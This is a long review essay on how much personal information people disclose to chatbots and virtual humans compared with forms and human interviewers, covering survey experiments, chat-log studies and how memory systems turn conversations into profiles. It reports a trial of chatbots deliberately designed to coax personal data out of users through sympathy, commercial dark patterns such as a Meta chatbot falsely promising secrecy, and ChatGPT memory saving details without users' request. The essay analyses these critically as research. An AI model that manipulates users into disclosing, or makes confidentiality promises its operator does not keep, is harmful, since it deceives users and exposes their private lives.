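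Technical failures removed five of the 29 volunteers. The remaining 24 reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymised one and 0.79 to the virtual human, which works out at 6, 8 and 19 symptoms in total. The differences between the virtual human and each form were significant, but the difference between the two forms was not. Anonymity alone seems to have made little difference, although an earlier study that the paper cites found two to four times as many mental health symptoms on anonymous forms. With only 24 people, a few answers can shift the result in either direction.

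The virtual human's questions were also worded differently. The form required yes-or-no answers, while the character invited people to talk, about bad dreams for instance. In a second study, the researchers used the character's wording on the form and tested a larger group of serving members and veterans. The 126 people who completed both reported an average of 1.05 symptoms on the anonymised form and 1.21 to the virtual human. This difference was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

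Nearly all of the increase came from people with milder problems. Those who scored below the middle of the group on a separate symptom checklist reported 0.17 on the form and 0.53 to the virtual human, while the others reported 1.95 and 1.92. The researchers suggest that a virtual human could find people who hide their symptoms from ordinary questionnaires, but part of this pattern could appear without any hiding. The checklist and the anonymised form were both questionnaires, so people who happened to tick few boxes on one would tend to tick few on the other. Their answers in an interview would then tend to rise towards the average.

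Everyone also completed the anonymised form before the interview, so they had already thought about the questions when the virtual human asked them. Speaking an answer also gives people more time to remember things than ticking a box does. The evidence that rapport adds to anonymity is therefore suggestive at best. In its favour, greater privacy cannot explain any extra disclosure to the virtual human. The interview was no more private than the form, and arguably less so, because the researchers recorded it on video.

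### A face can cost candour

A human-looking interviewer might also bring back some of the embarrassment that a form removes. Pickard and Roster (2020) tested this by randomly assigning 158 students at an American university to one of three interviews with open-ended, sensitive questions. One group heard a recorded voice with no face, as in ACASI. Another talked to an animated character, and the third to a human interviewer. Trained judges rated how much the students disclosed, and the students rated their own disclosure.

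The students disclosed more to the faceless voice than to the two interviewers with faces taken together. The amount they disclosed to the animated character and to the human did not differ significantly. Pickard and Roster conclude that the mere presence of a human face can inhibit disclosure. Lind and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2013 experiment. On most of the sensitive questions they examined, people disclosed more to a computer voice alone than to a computer interviewer with an animated face.

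This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people relax as soon as nobody is judging them. With the animated character, there was no person in the room and no live judge, yet students disclosed about as much as they did to a human. They may have reacted to the face out of habit. But with about 53 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about half a standard deviation, and the effect of belief in the SimSensei experiment was smaller than that. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest advantage for the character over the human. Because the analysis pooled the two interviewers with faces, it is also unclear how much more students disclosed to the voice alone than to the animated character.

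Comfort may be a poor guide to what people will say. In a study by Pickard, Roster and Chen, which *Better Data from AI Users* lists in a table of prior work, participants preferred animated interviewers for more sensitive topics and human interviewers for less sensitive ones. When Pickard and Roster later measured disclosure itself, the animated interviewer had no clear advantage.

### When people think they are talking to a person

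In text chats, researchers have found that people disclose less when told they are talking to a machine, or that it makes no difference, contrary to what the SimSensei result suggests. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues had 22 adults chat twice with the same scripted bot, introduced once as a chatbot called D12 and once as a research assistant called Sam. According to *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025), people wrote longer answers to Sam and felt they had disclosed more. Most of them suspected that Sam was a bot too, so the name and introduction seem to have mattered more than any firm belief about what Sam was.

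The questions covered work, health, social life and personal goals, which most people can discuss without shame. Longer answers may reflect politeness, since one-word replies to a research assistant are rude. Participants' answers to D12 were shorter but more emotional. With 22 participants, this is a hint about how people treat a named person in a chat, and it is little evidence about how they share secrets.

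*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with a language model. In two randomised studies, 492 students exchanged written answers with a partner for about 15 minutes, taking turns on questions designed to make strangers feel close. The partner's answers were written in advance, some by real students and some by PaLM 2, a Google language model writing as six invented students. In part of the research, some participants were told that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which was true.

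People wrote less when their partner was labelled an AI. Their answers averaged 182 words, compared with 198 when the partner was labelled human. They also felt less close to the supposed AI, but their self-disclosure scores were almost identical, at about 34.1 for both.

That score comes from software that looks for words about the self, emotions and social life. It measures reasonably well how personal a text sounds, but it cannot identify a secret. If the man with the hidden debt typed "I owe $9,000 and my partner has no idea", the software would pick up only the pronouns and the word "partner". The exchange also differed from an interview, since both sides answered the same questions and the conversation partner's prepared answers could not respond to anything the participant had written.

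In a 2018 experiment with 98 people on an online chat platform, Ho, Hancock and Miner studied what people gain from disclosing. Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* explains that the researchers randomly assigned what participants would talk about, such as their feelings about a concern. Those who disclosed to a chatbot benefited as much, emotionally and in other ways, as those who disclosed to a person, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, and talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts. This suggests that people can find it rewarding to confide in a chatbot, which may bring them back, though it doesn't show that they disclose as much to a chatbot as to a person.

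*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies that compared disclosure to artificial and human partners who were equally good at the task. The average difference was negligible, at 0.025 standard deviations. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.16 in favour of humans to 0.21 in favour of machines. In a Bayesian analysis, the results were about 11 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

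This average rules out a large general advantage for machines that converse. Weisband and Kiesler's figure of 0.62 for computer forms over face-to-face interviews lies far outside the range. But the review counted any sharing of personal thoughts, feelings or experiences as self-disclosure, embarrassing or not, and survey computers also had almost no advantage on harmless questions. The average could also be zero because people tell machines more about some topics and less about others, and nine studies are too few to test this. The full review's studies date from 2003 to 2024, so they provide little evidence about the newest chatbots.

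People in the same review did treat machines differently in other ways. They shared less money with machines in economic games and felt less guilt towards them, so caring less about a partner evidently does not make people disclose more to it.

### When the machine confides first

People who hear something personal often feel that they should offer something personal in return. In 2000 Youngme Moon, a marketing researcher, tested whether this reciprocity extends to computers, using a text-only program as the interviewer. According to *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026), people disclosed more when the computer gave some information about itself before asking a question. The computer had nothing personal to reveal, so people were responding to the form of the exchange.

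Kang and Gratch, in *People Like Virtual Counselors That Highly-Disclose About Themselves*, adapted Moon's questions for a virtual human. They randomly assigned 57 adults to a character that said something about itself before all ten questions, before only the first three, or before none. The character did not pretend to have had a human life. For example, before asking what people were most proud of about themselves, it mentioned that it was a patient listener.

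Two coders sorted what people said into low, medium and high intimacy. People gave more medium-intimacy information to the character that disclosed most, and liked that character more, but the amount of high-intimacy information did not change significantly. With about 19 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect there. On this evidence, reciprocity gets people to share more than small talk, but there is no sign that it gets them to share their most intimate information.

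Kleinert and colleagues found a similar but weak pattern with a language model. When all participants believed their partner was human and the questions were personal, the model's answers scored higher on self-disclosure than the real students' answers (38.0 against 32.3). Participants in turn disclosed slightly more to the model than to the students (34.8 against 33.3, p = 0.049). A partner's score explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in participants' own scores. Each participant saw one of only 12 prepared partners, so a few unusually open ones could have produced the result.

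Reciprocity can also fail. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the findings on machines that disclose about themselves as mixed. One chatbot encouraged people to share deeper thoughts over time, while another disclosed a good deal about itself without creating intimacy. *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* (2021) reports that disclosure by a conversation partner helped when it came with emotional support. A chatbot that talked about itself but offered no support relieved less stress than one that did not respond at all.

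### When human likeness helps

A name, a face or a friendly manner seems to get people to say more about ordinary matters, such as their work and their goals. When the answer is shameful, the same features can make people feel they have an audience, which they were hoping to avoid. The man with the debt might say more about his job to "Sam" than to "Chatbot D12", and still find it easier to type the $9,000 into a plain form. No single experiment has shown this whole pattern, but it would explain why Pickard and Roster, who asked sensitive questions, found that a face reduced disclosure, while Warren-Smith and colleagues, who asked mild ones, found that a human introduction increased it.

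The kind of likeness may also matter. In an experiment summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a chatbot appeared with a small stylised photo of a woman, a picture of a robot or a plain circle. People disclosed more, and in greater depth, to the one with the woman's photo. The photo might have done no harm because a still picture does not watch anybody. Yet the review *From robots to chatbots* lists a study of counselling sessions in which people disclosed less to a chatbot that had a visual cue, especially if it also had an introverted personality. Physical presence seems to be a disadvantage, since *Better Data from AI Users* lists an experiment in which a character on a screen was better than a humanoid robot at getting people to disclose.

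People also consider what the listener can do with the answer. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 adults to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about whether they ever saw or heard things that others did not. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor online and 3.85 with a chatbot. The gap between the doctor in person and the chatbot was 0.59 standard deviations. The researchers attributed this gap to a lack of trust. A patient who needs treatment also has good reason to tell someone who can provide it.

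These answers were guesses about an imaginary conversation, and people often misjudge what they would do. The comparison between the chatbot and the online doctor, which found no significant difference, is even weaker evidence because most people who saw the online doctor's messages agreed that they had probably been dealing with a machine. Average agreement was 5.12 out of 7 for the online doctor and 5.92 for the chatbot.

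Fear of consequences can matter more than whether a person or a virtual human asks the questions. In the second study by Lucas and colleagues, people still on active duty reported an average of 0.16 symptoms, compared with 1.27 for veterans, and the virtual human did not narrow the gap. The veterans may have been less well. But someone who could lose a security clearance has to trust the organisation that keeps the recording, even when the interviewer is a sympathetic virtual human.

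For socially anxious people, a machine may have a clearer advantage. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes a study in which talking to a robot caused less tension than talking to a human, and people with higher social anxiety felt less anxious. In earlier work by the paper's research team, people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot, so lower tension did not always mean fuller answers.

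Nearly all of these experiments measured a first meeting, and the balance may shift as people get to know the machine. Gratch and colleagues cite research by Vardoulakis in which patients who talked repeatedly to a virtual human increasingly gave answers that made them look good, while patients who used a text system did so less and less. People may start to care what a character thinks of them once it feels like an acquaintance. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes another study, in which people who talked to a social robot ten times over five weeks disclosed more as the weeks went by. Both findings could be right, because people can tell an acquaintance more about themselves while taking more care over how they come across.

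## What people tell chatbots, and how design draws out more

In nearly all of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the machine and wrote the questions. Chat logs come from people who picked the chatbot and the subject themselves, so the logs show how much personal information people give to chatbots in ordinary use, and in what kinds of conversation. The logs can't show whether the same people would have told a human less, because there are no matching conversations with a human to compare.

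### What the logs contain

European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people, half of them in the United States, to request their ChatGPT histories and share them. The histories contained about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it). Participants wrote most of these messages before they had heard of the study, so they had little reason to tailor them to researchers, though anyone with something to hide could decline to take part.

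The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label each turn by whether the user had revealed personal data and whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant that carries out tasks, an advisor that gives guidance, or a companion. More than 35 per cent of companion turns contained personal data, compared with 18 to 20 per cent of turns in the other two roles.

However, only 14 per cent of turns were companion turns, so they account for roughly a quarter of the turns with personal data. The other three quarters came from people who wanted advice or needed a task done. More than half of the conversations about job searches and drafting emails contained personal data, about the same share as for health (51 per cent) and mental health. Someone who pastes in a CV or names a colleague in an email discloses personal data under the legal definition the researchers used, but is hardly confiding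 in the chatbot.

The difference between the roles is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The same model applied both labels, so it might label a message about a quarrel with a sister as companion because of the same sentence that counts as personal data. Role play made up 43 per cent of companion conversations, and a model could mistake a character's invented divorce for the user's own. When the researchers checked 262 turns by hand, GPT-4o's labels for personal data were 79 per cent accurate. But the model found personal data in only 22 per cent of turns, so if accuracy meant a simple yes or no, a labeller that always answered no would have scored about as well.

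Disclosure also became more common over time. Early in the data, between 60 and 70 per cent of participants revealed something personal, and the share rose to over 90 per cent after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Karnam and colleagues suggest that people may have come to trust the system more. Heavier use could produce the same rise, even if people were no more open in any one conversation. Overall, 35 per cent of conversations contained personal data. At that rate, a person who has two conversations in a month has a 58 per cent chance of revealing something at least once, and a person who has six has a 92 per cent chance.

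The researchers accepted only heavy users, with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants averaged about 460 conversations. If 35 per cent of those contained personal data, the average history held about 160 such conversations, far more personal material than a survey usually collects from one respondent.

### Heavy disclosers on Character.AI

Conversations are often more intimate on services that people use for company. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where chatbots play friends, lovers, therapists and fictional characters (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*). Only 11.8 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51 per cent described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

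The researchers also collected 464,687 chat messages from 237 of these users. In about 80 per cent of the sessions, users sought some emotional or social support. Where people disclosed the most, they most often discussed emotional distress (60.8 per cent), suicidal thoughts (18.0 per cent) and substance use (17.5 per cent).

Some of what people tell chatbots may be fiction. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* gives three examples of emotional support. In one, a user talks about a difficult childhood and neglectful parents. In another, a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy in an ongoing conflict, which sounds like role-play.

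According to the supplement, people who donated their chats were more willing to disclose things to chatbots, had lower well-being and were more often single than those who didn't donate. Heavy disclosers are therefore over-represented in the chat data. But donors chose which conversations to send and could black out passages first, so the most sensitive material may be missing. The team adjusted some of its analyses for who donated, but this can't recover what donors left out.

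The finding about well-being comes from the full survey, which measured how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts and experiences with chatbots. Among those who used chatbots mainly for companionship, a group of only about 130, people who were more willing to disclose had lower well-being. Among everyone else, the association was slightly positive. When the researchers instead identified companionship from how users described their relationship with the chatbot, this difference was no longer statistically significant.

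Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a news report from the researchers' own university, claims that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". The study can't show that, because it surveyed participants only once and their unhappiness may have come first. A woman whose mother has just died, for example, is less happy and has more to confide, whatever the chatbot replies. Participants with fewer friends and relatives to talk to were also both more willing to disclose to chatbots and lower in well-being. To find out whether confiding causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to confide in a chatbot or not.

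A follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Initial disclosure had no significant direct link with later well-being, and only a very small indirect one through continued disclosure. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start disclosed more a year later, but those who disclosed more at the start did not go on to use chatbots more intensively. This suggests that intensive use comes before disclosure, but the evidence is weak because 63 per cent of the original participants dropped out. The measures also overlap, since the intensity scale in the earlier study included a question about how many chatbots people felt comfortable discussing private matters with.

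*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a separate 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek company from chatbots, which may in turn have made them lonelier.

### Things people keep from each other

These logs don't record what users had already told their friends. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), which surveyed nearly 2,000 American adults, comes closer to testing whether people disclose more to chatbots than to other people. Among those who used AI, 32 per cent said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The figure was 56 per cent among self-described AI enthusiasts, 43 per cent among users with children at home and 25 per cent among users without.

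DuckDuckGo sells privacy and markets its own chatbot service as private, so it benefits if people believe they are telling other companies their secrets. Its list of main findings also describes the parents' answers as things they had "never shared with another person", which is a much stronger claim than the answers support. A person who had told a husband but not a doctor could honestly answer yes, and almost everybody keeps something from a colleague.

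Even taking the 32 per cent figure at face value, we would need to know how many people had told a friend or a doctor something they had kept from a chatbot before concluding that chatbots have an advantage. That number could easily be larger. The survey still makes it plausible that a substantial minority of users have confided something to a chatbot that at least one important person in their lives doesn't know.

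### Feeling unobserved while being recorded

Computer surveys in the 1990s got more candid answers under conditions that chatbots mostly lack. Survey organisations usually promise confidentiality and ask each question once. The computer's small advantage over paper may also be limited to anonymous surveys. A chatbot account often carries an email address or a payment card, the company usually stores the conversation, and the conversation has no fixed end. From the survey evidence alone, one would not expect people to be especially candid in an account under their own name.

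Chatbot users also have a reason to disclose that survey respondents lack. The man with the hidden debt can't get a useful budget unless he mentions the $9,000, whereas he would lose nothing by hiding it from a survey. He may therefore tell the chatbot simply because the help depends on it. The information is just as useful to anyone who wants to build a profile of him, whatever his reason for sharing it.

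Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, most of them on Replika, about how they decided what to share. They draw on a distinction between horizontal privacy (from other individuals, such as friends and partners) and vertical privacy (from companies and governments). A companion app can offer a lot of horizontal privacy but very little vertical privacy. One participant said of their Replika that "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". Another worried mostly about the company behind the chatbot, and much less about the technology.

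Many of the participants trusted the character but distrusted the company that owned it. They told it about their health, families and sex lives, but several used false names, withheld photographs or signed up with a spare email address. Some worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would learn too much from them, because they saw the shared history as the relationship itself.

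As with the sealed envelope, people seem less inhibited by someone who will read their words later than by an audience that is present as they speak. They may hold back most from people they will have to face again. The man is hiding his debt from his partner. An employee of the chatbot company who read the conversation would also learn about the debt, but he doesn't have to live with that employee.

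Some people are also calm because they don't know what can happen to their chats. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 53 per cent did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbot companies train their models on conversations by default. Only 25 per cent knew that the police or a court can demand the chats. Ignorance doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because most of the users Chiu and Foote interviewed knew that the company kept their words and confided anyway. But those users had agreed to discuss their companions with a researcher, and the team recruited some of them from a Replika forum, so they may be more attached to the apps and less worried about the risk than most users.

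### A chatbot built to collect personal data

Designers can also set out to increase disclosure. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in a randomised trial led from King's College London. They built four chatbot designs on each of three freely available language models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and one from Mistral. Each of 502 people chatted with one version on any subject they liked. The researchers told participants only that they wanted to learn about people's experience with a chatbot, and explained the real purpose afterwards.

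Software then counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, using a list of 103 categories, from names and hobbies to credit card numbers. Its labels agreed well with those of a researcher who coded 60 of the conversations by hand. Participants rated how much they trusted the chatbot and said whether they had given it false details. The researchers checked a sample of those who admitted giving false details against the recruitment platform's records and confirmed 40 cases.

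| Design | What the chatbot did | Personal data collected | Trust | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally | Least | Baseline | 3 |
| Direct | Openly asked for personal data throughout | Most | Lower than benign and reciprocal | 16 |
| User-benefit | Helped with the request, then asked | About as much as direct | Lower than benign | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Helped, responded with sympathy, then asked | More than benign, less than the other two | Same as benign | 4 |

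More than 90 per cent of the people who talked to one of the three data-seeking designs disclosed something personal. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), a press summary, reports that such chatbots can get users to reveal up to 12.5 times as much personal information. That ratio depends heavily on the baseline, a benign chatbot that rarely asked for personal data in about 85 per cent of its conversations and received almost none from most people. The contrast therefore shows mainly that people answer when a chatbot asks, which is important but not surprising.

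Comparing the three data-seeking designs with one another is more informative, because they asked for personal data about equally often but differed in how they asked. The sympathetic design collected less data than the two blunter ones, but the researchers called it the "clear winner" because it aroused less suspicion and people were less inclined to lie to it.

Accuracy could matter more than volume, as an invented example shows. Suppose a blunt chatbot collects ten details from a user, four of them false, and a sympathetic one collects seven, one of them false. Both collect six true details, but a detail from the blunt chatbot has a 60 per cent chance of being true, compared with 86 per cent for the sympathetic one, so the second profile is much safer to act on. The sympathetic chatbot's user is also more likely to come back.

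The count also treats every piece of information alike, so an age and a fear of dying would each have counted as one item in the trial. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) instead grades disclosures by depth, from public facts through preferences and personal meaning to emotional vulnerability. In the trial, people most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often gave sensitive details such as income or illness. Some of the blunt designs' lead may come from shallow facts, since those designs tended to ask for names, ages and cities.

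### Why sympathy worked

In the reciprocal design, the chatbot acknowledged what users said, offered emotional support, told them short stories about other people in similar situations, avoided judging, and assured them of confidentiality. Participants' comments suggest that the relevance of its questions mattered as much as its warmth. The questions usually followed from the user's problem, so answering felt like part of getting help.

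The other designs often broke that connection. One participant wanted advice about changing jobs and expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and an age. Another was describing siblings when the chatbot asked for their contact details. Participants expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct design and a fifth of those with the user-benefit design. Nobody expressed discomfort with the reciprocal design, although a few people found its stories about others inauthentic.

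That complaint fits the earlier experiments, in which machines that talked about themselves had mixed results. The name "reciprocal" may therefore overstate how much the exchange of confidences mattered compared with ordinary attentiveness. The trial can't settle this because the researchers tested the techniques together. A chatbot that asked relevant questions in a neutral tone might have done just as well.

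People also disclosed more to the largest of the three models, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model), than to either of the smaller ones. They complained that it asked several questions at once, but they did not trust it less. Current models are far more fluent than any of these and may be better at fitting a question to the moment, but the trial does not show how much more people would disclose as a result.

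The researchers also gave 50 new people a form that invited them to share personal details in return for a more personalised chat, and compared them with two of the groups that had used the largest model. Only 24 per cent of the people given the form shared any details, compared with 97.5 per cent of those who talked to the user-benefit chatbot and 93 per cent of those who talked to the reciprocal one. Answers on the form were short, such as a taste for country music, while one participant told the reciprocal chatbot about meeting their partner at 16 and about a mother who still opposed the marriage.

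The form and the chatbots differed in more than format, so the result is weaker evidence for conversation over forms than it appears. The form had a button for continuing without giving any data, and people had to decide before they had received any help. The chatbots had no such button and asked after the conversation had begun. A fairer test would ask the same questions in a form and in a chat, with the same option to continue without answering. The trial shows how much design can change what people disclose to a machine, but it included no human interviewer, so it can't show whether a sympathetic stranger would have learned more.

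Zhan and colleagues paid people to chat once on a university's website, where they may have felt safer than on an unknown app. Still, many gave false details that the recruitment platform already had right, so they evidently weren't treating the chatbot as just another part of the study. The researchers had planned to publish the conversations without names but decided against it, because details such as career dates could still identify someone. Chiu and Foote interviewed a companion chatbot user who had been happy to share any text, assuming nobody could trace it back.

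### Patterns in commercial chatbots

Chatbots can work in some of these ways even if the companies that make them have no secret plan to harvest data. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, examined chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Replika and Character.AI for "dark patterns", design choices that lead users to act against their own interests or to give away more than they intend. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* reports that the researchers catalogued 37.

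Some chatbots ask for more information before they will answer in detail, and some encourage users to share things so that the chatbot can remember them. Others promise a secrecy that the company does not provide. When researchers asked a Meta chatbot to promise not to tell, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." Friends who say this mean that they won't gossip, and a chatbot can more or less keep that promise. But the company receives the conversation, and other firms may too. A user who takes the promise literally mistakes horizontal privacy, which is privacy from other people, for vertical privacy, which is privacy from companies.

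A catalogue like this shows that the patterns exist, but not how often users encounter them or how much more users disclose because of them. Some patterns are also hard to tell apart from good service. A chatbot that suggests a budget needs to know the user's income, but not their surname. A reasonable test is whether the detail would change the advice, but users often can't judge that until they have shared it.

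The ChatGPT histories give a rough idea of how common one such feature has become. Karnam and colleagues looked for replies that ended with a follow-up question, a suggestion or a request for information. Users took up at least one of these invitations in about 11 per cent of conversations before GPT-4o and almost 50 per cent afterwards. About 60 per cent of the conversations in which users took up an invitation contained personal data, compared with about 40 per cent of those in which they ignored every invitation. Part of that gap arises because supplying a requested detail counted as taking up an invitation. Longer conversations also give users more chances both to take up an invitation and to disclose personal data.

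The difference was smaller for human-like wording. Users revealed personal data in 26 per cent of turns when ChatGPT used expressions such as "I'm glad" or otherwise presented itself as a person, and in 20 per cent when it did not. People treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35 per cent of spoken turns and 14 per cent of other turns. Neither comparison was an experiment, so the wording and the use of speech may not have caused these differences. A user who is upset will probably receive a more sympathetic reply, and one who wants company may choose to speak rather than type.

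A chatbot's memory may matter more than its wording, at least to people who use companion apps. Several people Chiu and Foote interviewed said they started with basic facts and shared more as the chatbot remembered earlier conversations and came to seem more like a person. One found it easy to "overshare, especially by mistake". Another was more careful with ChatGPT, which felt like an intelligent box to put information into.

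What a user discloses can change how a chatbot responds later in the same conversation. Kwok and colleagues used software to simulate users who disclosed more or less about themselves, then gave language models the same message after different conversation histories. The replies differed, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. These differences arose from the text of the chat alone, without a stored profile of the user, and most were still detectable, though smaller, after four turns of shallower talk.

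## How a conversation becomes a profile

The chat log now contains the man's confession about his hidden debt, but it is not yet a profile of him. A language model keeps nothing between conversations, so if the chatbot seems to remember him three weeks later, other software has saved some text about him and added it to the model's input.

The system extracts what he stated and may also infer things he did not. It condenses both into a few lines of stored text, which is the chatbot's memory. When he asks about the car repair, the system puts those lines in front of his question, and the model answers using both. Unless the stored text records where each item came from, nothing in that input distinguishes what he said from what the system guessed. A wrong guess can then affect later answers until somebody corrects it.

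Companies carry out these steps differently and often change them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial chatbots, began with nine products but had to leave out Meta AI and Perplexity because both dropped long-term memory during the study.

### What ChatGPT saved about people's health

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) compared what people told ChatGPT about their health with what the system saved. The study covered 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their histories through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The histories of 766 participants also contained a total of 7,051 memory entries. The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.3 to label the health information in each conversation and entry and to score the privacy risk from 1 to 5.

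The model detected health information in 21 per cent of conversations and 41 per cent of memory entries. Most of the difference comes from a broad definition, because the researchers counted a person's age, sex or occupation as health information when it gave context to a health question. Such details made up 62 per cent of the health disclosures in memory and about 40 per cent of those in conversations. Without them, health information appears in about 16 per cent of memory entries and 13 per cent of conversations.

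High or extreme risk scores were almost equally common in conversations (3.62 per cent) and memory entries (3.63 per cent). Symptoms were rarer in memory entries (1.8 per cent) than in conversations (3.4 per cent). These figures don't support Zaman and Hoque's claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses.

Still, a sensitive detail can matter more once the system saves it as a memory. An old chat about addiction treatment stays in an archive unless someone opens it or the system searches it, but a memory entry about the treatment can become part of the input when the same person asks for help with a job application. Saving a statement can also change its meaning. In one example, which the researchers disguised with invented details, the system recorded that the user "experiences" a persistent dry cough and an evening fever. The user had a cough that week, but the entry makes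 it sound like a lasting condition.

About 95 per cent of the entries appeared without any request that the researchers could detect. Their software looked for phrases such as "remember this" in the user's preceding message, in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. It would have missed requests worded differently, such as "from now on, assume I'm vegetarian", but it is unlikely to have missed most of them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) reports a nearly identical figure of 96 per cent for 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 users. OpenAI told users on its help page at the time, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Users could delete entries or turn memory off, but when Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, it did not always display a notice when it saved something.

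Dash also found that about 28 per cent of the memories included personal data as European law defines it, and 52 per cent included psychological insights about the user. The user's own words directly supported 84 per cent of the memories. The other 16 per cent, or about four entries for the average user, had weaker support. They may be true, but they are the first place to look for guesses that the system stored as facts.

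Zaman and Hoque's figures describe ChatGPT's older memory, which saved separate entries during a conversation. OpenAI has since introduced a background process it calls "dreaming", which draws on many conversations and rewrites the memory as a whole. This could remove outdated details such as the week-old cough. It also gives the system far more material for inferring things the user never said in any single chat.

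### Working out what people did not say

In 2023 Staab and colleagues gave language models comments by real Reddit users and asked them to infer facts such as the writers' location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. Researchers have since built automated systems that both gather and interpret a person's online activity, and one of these clearly beat the 2023 method on a set of invented profiles. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SynthPAI* compares how well 18 models infer up to eight such attributes from 7,823 comments by 294 invented Reddit users. The lab does not list the test as saturated, a term for tests on which models score too high for the results to be informative.

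Ordinary chats with an assistant may reveal less than Reddit comments, since many are requests to fix an email or a spreadsheet. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested this on real ChatGPT histories, after software had removed identifying details. Llama 3.3 then predicted each user's age bracket, gender and country, with weighted F1 scores of 0.51 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country. F1 scores run from 0 to 1, and they fall when a model misses members of a group or puts the wrong people in it.

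These scores mean little without a baseline. Suppose two thirds of the users are men. A program that ignores the chats and always answers "man" is right 67 per cent of the time and has a weighted F1 of about 0.53. If the largest age bracket holds 40 per cent of users, always naming that bracket scores about 0.23. Both proportions are close to those in Zaman and Hoque's sample, which came from the same website. If the users here were similar, the model learned a good deal from the chats about both age and gender, although it still got many people's ages wrong.

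The same participants had also shared their search and viewing histories, which were about as revealing as the chats. The best source depended on the attribute and the platform. So a company that already has someone's searches would probably learn little more about their basic demographics from the chats.

### Personality from chats

Advertisers can buy data on a person's age and country, but data on personality is harder to buy. Several teams have tried to use models to infer personality from text. They usually measure the "Big Five" traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability, and compare the model's guesses with the person's answers to a questionnaire. They often report the match as a correlation, r, which is 0 when the guesses are unrelated to the answers and 1 when they line up perfectly.

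In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook updates. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's self-reported scores. Later research used live conversations with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot was instructed to draw out information about personality, and 0.22 when its instructions put more weight on natural conversation. Participants found both versions equally natural and pleasant.

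If these guesses were used only to say whether someone is above or below the middle of the population on a trait, and scores were bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.22 would mean being right about 57 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.29 would mean about 59 per cent, and 0.44 about 65 per cent, which still puts roughly one person in three on the wrong side. Flipping a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time.

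Conversations in experiments may also be more personal than everyday ones. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) instead used 62,090 real chats from 668 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States, who also took a personality test. They trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, to predict the users' traits. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a short summary for investors, reports that accuracy was up to 61 per cent and improved with longer histories.

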